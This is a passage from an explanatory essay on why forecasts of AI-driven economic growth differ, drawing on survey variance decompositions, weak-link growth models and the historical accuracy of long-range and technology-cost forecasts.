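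That comparison is rough, because the survey's figures come from revenue, which a firm can raise by taking customers from a rival without adding anything to the economy. The finance chiefs also believed the gains were much larger than their revenue implied. Sales may not have caught up with the gains yet, or the finance chiefs may be mistaken. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools are now old, but the study is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own gains.

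### Missing jobs and missing effects

In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers believe that firms are hiring fewer people, not laying more off. They warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

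The 1.5 million figure comes from extending the earlier trend, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. There are about 31.9 million, a gap of 4.5% after almost seven years. The gap disappears if white-collar employment would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly than before even without AI, perhaps because more people are retiring. Employment also began to fall only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when very few firms were using AI, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may be holding down hiring now.

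Better evidence comes from comparing workers within the same firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used US payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general rise in interest rates can't easily explain the fall. The result also holds when technology companies are excluded. But a firm that over-hired junior programmers in 2021 could still produce the same pattern.

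A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked government records to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Two years after ChatGPT's release, its effect on earnings and working hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an effect larger than 2%. Firms that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not hire fewer young workers than other firms did. The study is strong evidence that workers can use AI widely for two years without any visible change in pay or hours, though Denmark may differ from the United States. It provides little evidence about the effects of later AI agents, because it measured the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before agents could carry out long tasks.

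### What GDP misses

GDP counts what people pay for, so it largely misses free services. If a free chatbot answers a legal question that would have cost $200, GDP falls by $200 even though the customer is better off. GDP can also miss improvements in quality. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% and helped doctors find 29% more cancers. GDP can record the saved work as a lower cost, but it doesn't count the years of life that earlier treatment may add.

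These gaps are too small to hide an economic transformation. Suppose 200 million Americans each get $50 a month of value from free AI services (invented figures). That is $120 billion a year, or about 0.4% of GDP. The statistics would miss this, but it would be a one-time gain. Growth of 10% a year would still show up in wages, profits, tax receipts and electricity use.

### What the data could have shown by now

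The data rule out some claims. If AI had added two percentage points to US growth in each of the past three years, output would be about 6% higher than it would have been without AI. Data revisions and free services left out of GDP are far too small to mask a difference of that size. The economy actually grew by about 2.5% a year, so the claim that AI has already transformed it is wrong.

The data can't rule out rapid change in the 2030s. The San Francisco Fed tested how early a boom becomes visible by running its statistical model on data that stop in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The result was unclear. The chance of a high-growth period was rising, and was higher using output per hour than using TFP. The results for the end of 2025 are similar. Economists in 1997 knew even less, because the model used figures that statisticians have since corrected. But many false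 starts might look the same in their second year, so the resemblance to 1997 is only mild evidence that a boom has begun.

A forecaster can calculate how much ordinary data should change their forecast. For example, they might give a 20% chance that growth will exceed 4% by 2035. They might also think that figures as ordinary as those of 2026 had a 90% chance of appearing if the acceleration is coming, and a 98% chance if it isn't. Their probability should then fall to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.98), or about 19%. If figures are still ordinary in 2032, and the forecaster thinks the chance of this was only 30% if the acceleration is coming and still 98% if it isn't, the same calculation lowers their probability from 20% to 7%.

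Industry data could show earlier than national data whether AI is raising productivity. If it is, total factor productivity (TFP) should grow fastest in the industries that have reorganised their work around AI, and the difference should be measurable while those industries are still too small to move the national total.

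## Finding where two forecasters disagree

Two people whose growth forecasts differ may disagree about AI, about the economy, or about both. They can find out by each stating three numbers: the chance of very capable AI by a given date, the growth they expect if it arrives, and the growth they expect if it doesn't. Karger and colleagues give an example with two imaginary forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if it happens | Growth if it doesn't | Overall expected growth |
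|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

If B adopted A's 40% but kept the same growth rates, B's overall forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing two thirds of the gap between them. If B adopted A's growth rates but kept the 10%, B's forecast would fall to 2.6% and the gap would widen. A and B therefore disagree mainly about AI, and they would learn little from debating economics.

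A disagreement about how rapid progress would affect the economy can produce a similar gap between overall forecasts. Suppose C and D both give rapid progress a 40% chance and both expect 2% growth without it. If it happens, C expects 8% growth and D expects 3%. Their overall forecasts are 4.4% and 2.4%, much like A's and B's. But new evidence that rapid progress is coming would push C's and D's forecasts further apart. If both raised their probability to 80%, the gap would double from 2 to 4 percentage points.

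### The case that the dispute is about AI

Of the 14 forecasts in Cunningham's collection, ten put AI's contribution to growth at 1.5 percentage points a year or less, while the two highest put it at 18 and 30 points. Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, the low forecasts assume modest AI and the high ones assume very powerful AI.

The forecasts in the collection are higher when they assume more capable AI. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points assumed AI that handles tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale and does no outdoor or physical work. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive. Such work makes up about 60% of the economy, so output gains 18% over ten years, or about 1.8 points a year. They added another point for faster innovation,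 for a total of 2.8. The following year Korinek, this time with Donghyun Suh, assumed far more capable AI, with machines learning to do every task within 20 years, and their model produced growth of 18% a year.

Compounding a low forecast gives another reason to believe Cunningham. An extra 0.5% a year for 20 years adds up to about 10% (1.005²⁰ = 1.105). An economist who expects that, and also expects AI to match people at every task within the 20 years, would seem to think human-level AI adds only about 10% to output. The US economy normally grows that much in four or five years. It is easier to believe that the economist doesn't expect human-level AI within the 20 years. But the forecast is also consistent with expecting it near the end of the period, or expecting firms to adopt it slowly.

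### Asking forecasters to assume rapid progress

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's explanation by asking people about capability and growth separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed five groups: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios, each describing what AI could do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people:

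- slow: AI completes half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes;
- moderate: AI completes almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can;
- rapid: AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents and shortens years of research to months or days, while robots can help in any home or factory.

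Economists gave these scenarios average chances of 39%, 47% and 14%. The researchers told participants that the scenarios described capability only, and that regulation or social norms could delay adoption. They then asked for growth forecasts, both overall and assuming each scenario in turn.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
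|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These answers are hard to square with Cunningham's explanation. The economists' forecasts imply that if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the economy in 2050 will be about 25% larger than they otherwise expect. That is more than the 10% in the compounding example, but it is still a small gain from such powerful machines, and the median economist forecast it after assuming them. (The true gain from AI would be somewhat larger, because the overall forecast already includes some benefit.)

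The AI specialists expected 5.3% growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, and the economists expected 3.5%. Both figures assume the same scenario, so different odds of rapid progress can't explain the gap. Different expectations about adoption don't seem to explain it either. In that scenario, the economists expected generative AI to assist with 62% of work hours in 2050, and the specialists expected 60%. But this measure leaves out work that machines do without human involvement, which is where the two groups might differ most.

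Slow adoption helps to explain the economists' near-term forecasts. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected it to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030. Karger and colleagues read the participants' written reasons. Besides slow adoption, economists mentioned the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, an ageing population, trade wars, and the chance that AI itself would cause unrest or lead many people to stop working.

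### Splitting the spread into four parts

To measure how much each kind of disagreement matters, the researchers split the variance of the growth forecasts. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is larger when forecasts are more spread out. For growth, they had asked participants for 10th and 90th percentiles as well as medians, both overall and assuming rapid progress. They fitted a distribution of possible growth rates to each person's answers and pooled the distributions.

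Let *Y* be growth, *F* the forecaster and *S* the scenario, which is either "rapid" or "not rapid" (slow and moderate combined). Let *m*(*S*) be the average growth that the whole group expects in scenario *S*. Then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*, *F*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *S*, *F*] | *S*)] + E[Var(*m*(*S*) | *F*)] + Var(E[*m*(*S*) | *F*])

Here E means an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The table lists the four parts in the same order as the formula.

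| What causes the spread | A and B | Economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own doubt about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's own doubt about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the chance of each scenario | 11% | 0.3% |

A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast gets four fifths of the weight in the group's expectation for that scenario. That expectation is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. Without rapid progress, the group expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%, which is 5.36 points lower. A's 40% and B's 10% are each 15 percentage points from their average, so disagreement about capability contributes (0.15 × 5.36)² = 0.65 to the variance.

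Disagreement about effects contributes much less. A's and B's growth forecasts differ by 2 points under rapid progress and by 0.4 points otherwise. Weighted in the same way, these differences contribute 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19. If each forecaster's standard deviation is 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise, the total variance is 6.05. Disagreement about capability therefore accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3%, which agrees with what B found by borrowing A's numbers.

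For the real economists, disagreement about effects contributed about fifty times as much to the variance as disagreement about capability. The economists' own uncertainty contributed far more than either, at almost 84%. The pattern was similar for other groups and dates. In the AI specialists' growth forecasts for 2050, for example, disagreement about effects accounted for 31% of the variance and disagreement about capability for 0.4%.

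A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance predicted only slightly higher growth than the other economists, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. LEAP's panellists, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress was more likely than the economists had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### How much the result depends on the survey

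The 0.3% doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their disagreement hardly affects the variance because they expect similar growth in every scenario. With two scenarios, the capability part of the formula simplifies to

Var(*p*) × (*m*(rapid) − *m*(not rapid))²

where *p* is each forecaster's probability of rapid progress. The published figures imply that the economists expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one point. Had they all expected it to add about seven points, the same disagreement about *p* would have mattered as much as their disagreement about effects.

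This makes the finding convincing for disputes among economists, but much less so for disputes between economists and AI insiders. Take an economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects 3.3% growth with it and 2.4% without, for an overall forecast of 2.5%. An insider, with numbers invented for this example, gives it a 60% chance and expects 20% growth with it and 3% without, for an overall forecast of 13.2%. If the economist adopts only the insider's probability, their forecast rises to 2.9%. If they adopt only the insider's growth rates, it rises to 5.4%. Most of the gap closes only when the economist changes both, so it is misleading to say that such a dispute is only about AI or only about the economy.

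Few people with the insider's views took part in the survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed it, 30 of whom worked at AI companies. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the strongest beliefs about AI. When pooling the forecasts, they also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. Those extreme answers are the ones Cunningham wanted to explain, although a cap is a sensible precaution in most surveys.

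Participants saw charts of historical data as they answered, which may also have pulled their forecasts towards the past. A person with no clear idea what rapid progress would do to growth might look at a line between 0 and 5% and choose a number near the top. This would bring the scenarios' growth rates closer together, and halving the difference between them cuts the capability part of the variance to a quarter. Nobody knows how large this effect was, but the researchers could measure it by hiding the charts from a random half of participants.

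Vague scenarios are a more basic problem. Two people who assume "rapid progress" may imagine AI that is barely past the threshold or far beyond it. Their growth forecasts would then differ because they assumed different capabilities, but the formula would count this as disagreement about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues think the problem is limited, since participants who departed from the scenario mostly made the same changes, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

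Combining the slow and moderate scenarios probably made little difference. It means that disagreement about which of the two is more likely gets counted as disagreement about effects, but economists expected 2.0% growth in one and 2.6% in the other. Even though the probabilities they gave varied widely, this disagreement would account for only one or two per cent of the variance.

### Why the last tasks matter so much

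Economists who expect modest growth from very capable AI often argue that production is only as fast as its slowest essential step. Suppose 100 workers make a product that requires 100 equally demanding tasks, with one worker on each task. The tasks are strict complements, meaning none can substitute for another. Machines then take over 50 of the tasks at almost no cost. If the 50 displaced workers stay idle, output doesn't rise, because the other 50 tasks go no faster. If they join the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets two workers and output doubles.

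If machines take over a share *β* of the tasks and workers move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *β*). The table shows the extra growth if this happens over 20 years.

| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 12.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 25.9% |

In this simple economy, a forecast that AI will add 0.5% a year to output is therefore equivalent to a forecast that machines will take over about a tenth of tasks in 20 years. Someone who expects them to take over half should expect output to grow much faster, even if tasks are strict complements. But this holds only if displaced workers can do the remaining work and there are enough machines to keep up with the higher output.

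The survey's rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at "most" tasks, which could mean 90% or 99%, and output differs tenfold between the two. An economist who says that some jobs will always need people is partly forecasting what AI will be able to do, though the claim may sound like one about the economy. Some of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues attribute to economic effects could therefore be about capability.

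Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the remaining tasks "weak links" and argues that growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of them. The history of computers supports him. As quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence that making one input almost free need not transform an economy, but weaker evidence about AI that can also do the tasks computers left to people.

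Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, turned the idea into a growth model, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Their tasks are not quite strict complements. They use an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, of 0.3, where 0 means that tasks can't replace one another at all and higher values mean that they can do so more easily. If machines become infinitely good at work that makes up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

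(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work makes up perhaps a third, and making it unlimited and free would raise output by 19%. The result depends heavily on *σ*. If *σ* were 0.5, free cognitive work would raise output by 50%, and if *σ* were 0.75, output would more than triple.

The 19% gain also leaves out what displaced workers could produce in other jobs. If they moved into the tasks that people still do and doubled the output of those tasks, while the output of existing machines didn't change, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Few accountants could become electricians within a year, but over 20 years new workers could train for different jobs. The 19% is therefore a better guide to the first few years after such a breakthrough than to the long run.

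Jones and Tonetti's full model allows workers to move and machines to keep improving. They ran it with two sets of assumptions. In the first, machines improve relative to people by 3.6% a year, the rate across US private business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, all machines improve by 9.5% a year, the rate in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

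These numbers are less certain than they look. To estimate how quickly past automation happened, Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. They call this measurement "heroic" and warn that the results may change. The fastest scenario seems to have changed already. Jones and Tonetti's March version has growth of just under 10% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written in July, cites 13%. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, partly because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. That part of his dispute with Jones is about AI capability, even though both are arguing about an economic model.

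### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, but mainly for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and separate inventing a method from building useful products with it and from getting people and organisations to change how they work. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so a sudden advance in the laboratory would not necessarily cause a sudden change in the economy.

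Weak links and slow adoption are both reasons to expect modest growth, but evidence from individual firms could show which is the main obstacle. If it is slow adoption, firms that have fully reorganised around AI should already be far more productive than their competitors, and economic growth should speed up as others copy them. If it is weak links, even the most committed firms should see modest gains, because the tasks they can't automate hold them back. An economist who relies on slow adoption should raise their forecast a great deal after seeing a few firms triple their output with the same staff. An economist who relies on weak links should also ask whether those firms had unusually few tasks left for people to do.

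*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) suggests why past technologies may be a poor guide to both. In software engineering, AI is starting to resemble a digital worker more than a tool. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the most out of electric motors, but a firm might be able to give a digital worker the same instructions and accounts as a new employee. The number of digital workers could also grow as fast as companies can build data centres, whereas Jones and Tonetti's model limits growth partly because the human workforce grows slowly. This argument depends on AI becoming reliable enough to work without close supervision, so it too combines a claim about capability with one about the economy.

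### When AI does the research

The highest forecasts depend on AI speeding up research. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the fifth of participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to cite scientific breakthroughs. Economists who expected modest growth agreed that AI could contribute most in research. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much faster research could become than about whether faster research would matter.

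The forecast of 30% growth a year comes from Epoch AI's GATE model. In the model, investors buy computing power, which allows AI to automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and investors spend part of the extra output on more computing power. Research also makes each unit of computing power more effective. According to Cunningham's summary, growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

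Explosive growth is possible even with weak links. With strict complements, automating 30% of tasks multiplies output by 1/0.7, or 1.43. Over 20 years, that adds 1.8% a year to growth, but over two years it adds about 20% a year. Much of the difference between modest and explosive forecasts can therefore come from how quickly they assume automation happens.

GATE makes it happen quickly by assuming that a planner invests whatever amount is best for society in the long run. For 2025 that amount was about $25 trillion, around four fifths of US GDP. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $450 billion on capital investment that year, less than a fiftieth as much. Investors may have been too cautious, but the gap also suggests that they didn't believe GATE's assumptions or couldn't have built data centres that fast. Epoch AI intends the model to provide qualitative insights,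 and its 30% is better read as what might follow from those assumptions than as a prediction.

Jones and Tonetti's model includes a similar loop between output and research, and they summarise its strength in one number, Φ. If output rises by 1%, society can pay for more research, and the resulting ideas eventually raise output by another Φ%. With Φ at 0.5, the further gains are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, which add up to another 1%. If Φ is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and growth keeps accelerating without limit.

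Jones and Tonetti estimate that Φ is 0.95 if machines keep improving as they have across private business, and 2.06 if all machines improve like computers. A small change in assumptions could push the lower estimate above 1. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas get harder to find at a rate set by a parameter of −2, and changing it to −1.8 would raise that estimate to about 1.02. Coey argues that AI could cause such a change by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

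Whether growth eventually explodes has little bearing on the next few decades. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations based on private business, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks almost the same for 75 years as one in which people keep 3% of tasks forever. Even with Φ at 2.06, the explosion takes about 40 years. Two forecasters could therefore disagree completely about explosive growth and still make the same forecast for 2040. Forecasts of explosive growth can also cover a long period. For example, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, cited by Karger and colleagues, give it roughly a 50% chance by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

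Coey's strongest objection to the slow scenarios is that companies would work hardest on whatever was holding them back. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, and researchers can't concentrate on bottlenecks. In practice, the last task that needs people would become very expensive, and whoever automated it would earn a fortune. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so it can't represent AI systems that improve themselves much faster than they improve medicine or farming. Coey doesn't model these effects, so it is unclear how much they would raise growth.

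Research also has weak links. Jones points out that computers invert matrices (a standard calculation) very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may take over those decisions too, but some delays don't depend on intelligence. Suppose a new drug takes five years to discover and five years to test on patients. If AI cut discovery to a day, the drug would arrive after about five years instead of ten. Researchers could test more drugs at once, but they would need more patients, clinics and money.

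Two forecasters who disagree about explosive growth could go through research field by field and estimate which steps will still need people, equipment or waiting time in 2035. Experiments on AI itself mostly run on computers, so they may have fewer such steps than experiments in medicine, energy or manufacturing. The forecasters might find they agree about how far AI will speed up AI research and disagree only about how soon the rest of the economy will benefit.

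## Checking the record of long-range and technology forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 yet, but people have been making long-range forecasts for more than a century, and thousands of those forecasts have reached their target dates. Researchers have compared some of them with what later happened in politics, technology and manufacturing costs. Forecasters have done well on some kinds of questions years ahead. It is harder to tell how far ahead anyone can forecast in general, because few of the old forecasts were precise enough to score.

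### Political experts and simple rules

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities about world events. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living had made about 28,000 forecasts. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Someone who answered these questions at random would be right a third of the time.

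On questions about their own field, experts struggled to forecast better than experts from other fields. On changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a rule that set each outcome's probability to its past frequency. That is a good reason to start from a base rate and depart from it only when one can say why.

People often exaggerate how badly the experts did in Tetlock's 2005 book. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, point out that the study did not show that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. It also provided little evidence about forecasts for ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains that "long-term" in the book usually meant three to five years, because only a few ten-year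 forecasts had come due. Accuracy fell over that span, but by less than he had expected from the way people describe the study.

### Questions that took 25 years to settle

Tetlock also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 some much longer-range questions. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 cases in which a border might move or a region might break away. By 2022 enough time had passed to score all these answers. The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts (lower is better).

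| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Rule: always predict the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Rule: always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The base-rate rule used the true frequency of change over those 25 years, which nobody could have known in advance, but the nuclear specialists still beat it easily. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the declarations that happened and a 9% chance to those that didn't, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and forecasters' errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear weapons as they looked further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what makes borders change.

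The nuclear result is encouraging but fragile. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers, so anyone who was right about those three would look skilled. The follow-up *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* concludes that the questions were probably easier than those in other tournaments and the forecasters unusually good. On the other hand, forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and the specialists still led when the researchers rescored the answers as if Iran had also acquired the bomb.

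The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists gave 5% on average and the others gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. A single decade without nuclear use can't show which figure was closer to the true risk. Forecasters who give explosive economic growth a very low probability will likewise score well every year until it happens, whether or not their probability was reasonable.

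### What became of predicted technologies

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale. By their average ratings, about 45% were good predictions that had come true. The experts gave some of their best ratings to widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

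Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95% of the list to come true, although Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, acknowledges that their wording is ambiguous. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance. They did much better on computers and communication, where about 80% of their forecasts came true, compared with less than about half in every other field.

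Earlier forecasters had a similar overall record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that less than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in a technology predicted it no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth may be less reliable than forecasts of AI capability. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

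Larger studies have compared forecasting methods. In a 2012 study for the US Department of Defense, described in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Carie Mullins's team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that only two made a significant difference to accuracy: how far ahead it looked and what method the forecaster used. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones.

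Events that experts predicted happened more often than those predicted by other methods, but quantitative methods predicted dates more accurately. A reader might therefore rely more on experts to judge whether AI will ever run a laboratory unaided, and more on trends to judge when. However, forecasters can extend a trend only if someone has already measured it, and subjects with measured trends may be easier to forecast. Nobody assigned methods to questions at random, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the method.

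### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts for ten or more years ahead have been, and concluded that he could learn little from the old ones. Many were too vague. A 1964 forecast expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but "wide access" could mean thousands of users or billions. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but his two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

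Even a checkable forecast may reveal little about skill. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a person who was right half the time could have been well calibrated or overconfident. They also had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. And there was usually no simple rule or rival forecaster to compare them with. For example, a 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air in 2000 was close to the true figure of about 370, but anyone who extended the existing trend might have come just as close.

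Muehlhauser then commissioned a new study, *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, in which Mullins extracted 769 long-range forecasts from 17 documents and judged 761 of them precise enough to assess. Muehlhauser found these results difficult to learn from too, partly for the same reasons. He was also unconvinced by how this study and that of Fye and colleagues had estimated the accuracy of random guessing, so the finding that most methods beat a random guess is weak evidence of skill. This problem doesn't affect the finding that accuracy falls over longer time horizons.

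### Testing trends in 53 technologies

Cost records avoid most of these problems because they contain a number for every year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected these records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year in the record, they extended the trend using only the previous six years of data and compared the result with actual costs up to 20 years later, which gave them 6,391 forecasts.

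They assumed that costs follow a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage plus or minus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from wherever the cost has ended up. A bad year therefore raises all later costs, and nothing pulls them back to the old line. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + *μ* + shock

Here *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *K* is the standard deviation of the shocks. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the standard deviation of the error in *y* is

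*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The term *τ* comes from the shocks, which partly cancel out, so four years of shocks produce only twice the error of one year. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift, which adds the same error every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the record covers, and beyond that the misjudged drift matters more.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The standard deviation is 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way on the logarithmic scale. Dividing and multiplying $0.15 by e^(1.96 × 0.76), or about 4.4, gives a range of $0.03 to $0.67.

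In the real data, good years tended to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones, so errors were larger than this formula implies. Farmer and Lafond widened the ranges to allow for these runs, and the wider ranges matched the errors well.

| Year | Middle forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, allowing for runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.00 | $0.55–1.00 |
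| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.25–1.01 | $0.20–1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.10–0.87 | $0.07–1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.03–0.67 | $0.02–1.13 |

*Prices per watt, in 2013 dollars.*

The top of the widest range for 2030 is more than fifty times the bottom. The forecast is still useful, because it gives only about a 5% chance that solar panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By the end of 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for about $0.10 a watt, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That was far below the middle forecast for the year ($0.27) but just inside the range that allows for runs.

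The test probably makes trend forecasts look a little more accurate than they would have been at the time. Farmer and Lafond used each product's whole record to decide whether its costs were falling, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have done. For instance, they left out nuclear electricity because its cost had risen, although many people in the 1960s would have expected it to fall. Experts also did badly on nuclear power, and for decades their forecasts of US costs were too low by a factor of about three. When trends were extended more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

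Some forecasters instead extend an experience curve, which assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. This isn't much of an independent check on a time trend, because in the tests in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), both methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Solar power and aircraft speed

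Official forecasters were slow to accept the solar trend. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, published scenarios year after year in which annual solar installations levelled off. Actual annual installations grew from about 8 gigawatts in 2009 to roughly 600 in 2024. The IEA did not present these scenarios as predictions, because most of them assumed that governments would add few new policies, but many readers treated them as predictions. Farmer and Lafond discuss an IEA scenario with high use of renewables in which solar panels still supplied only 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar's actual share had already reached about 7% by 2024.

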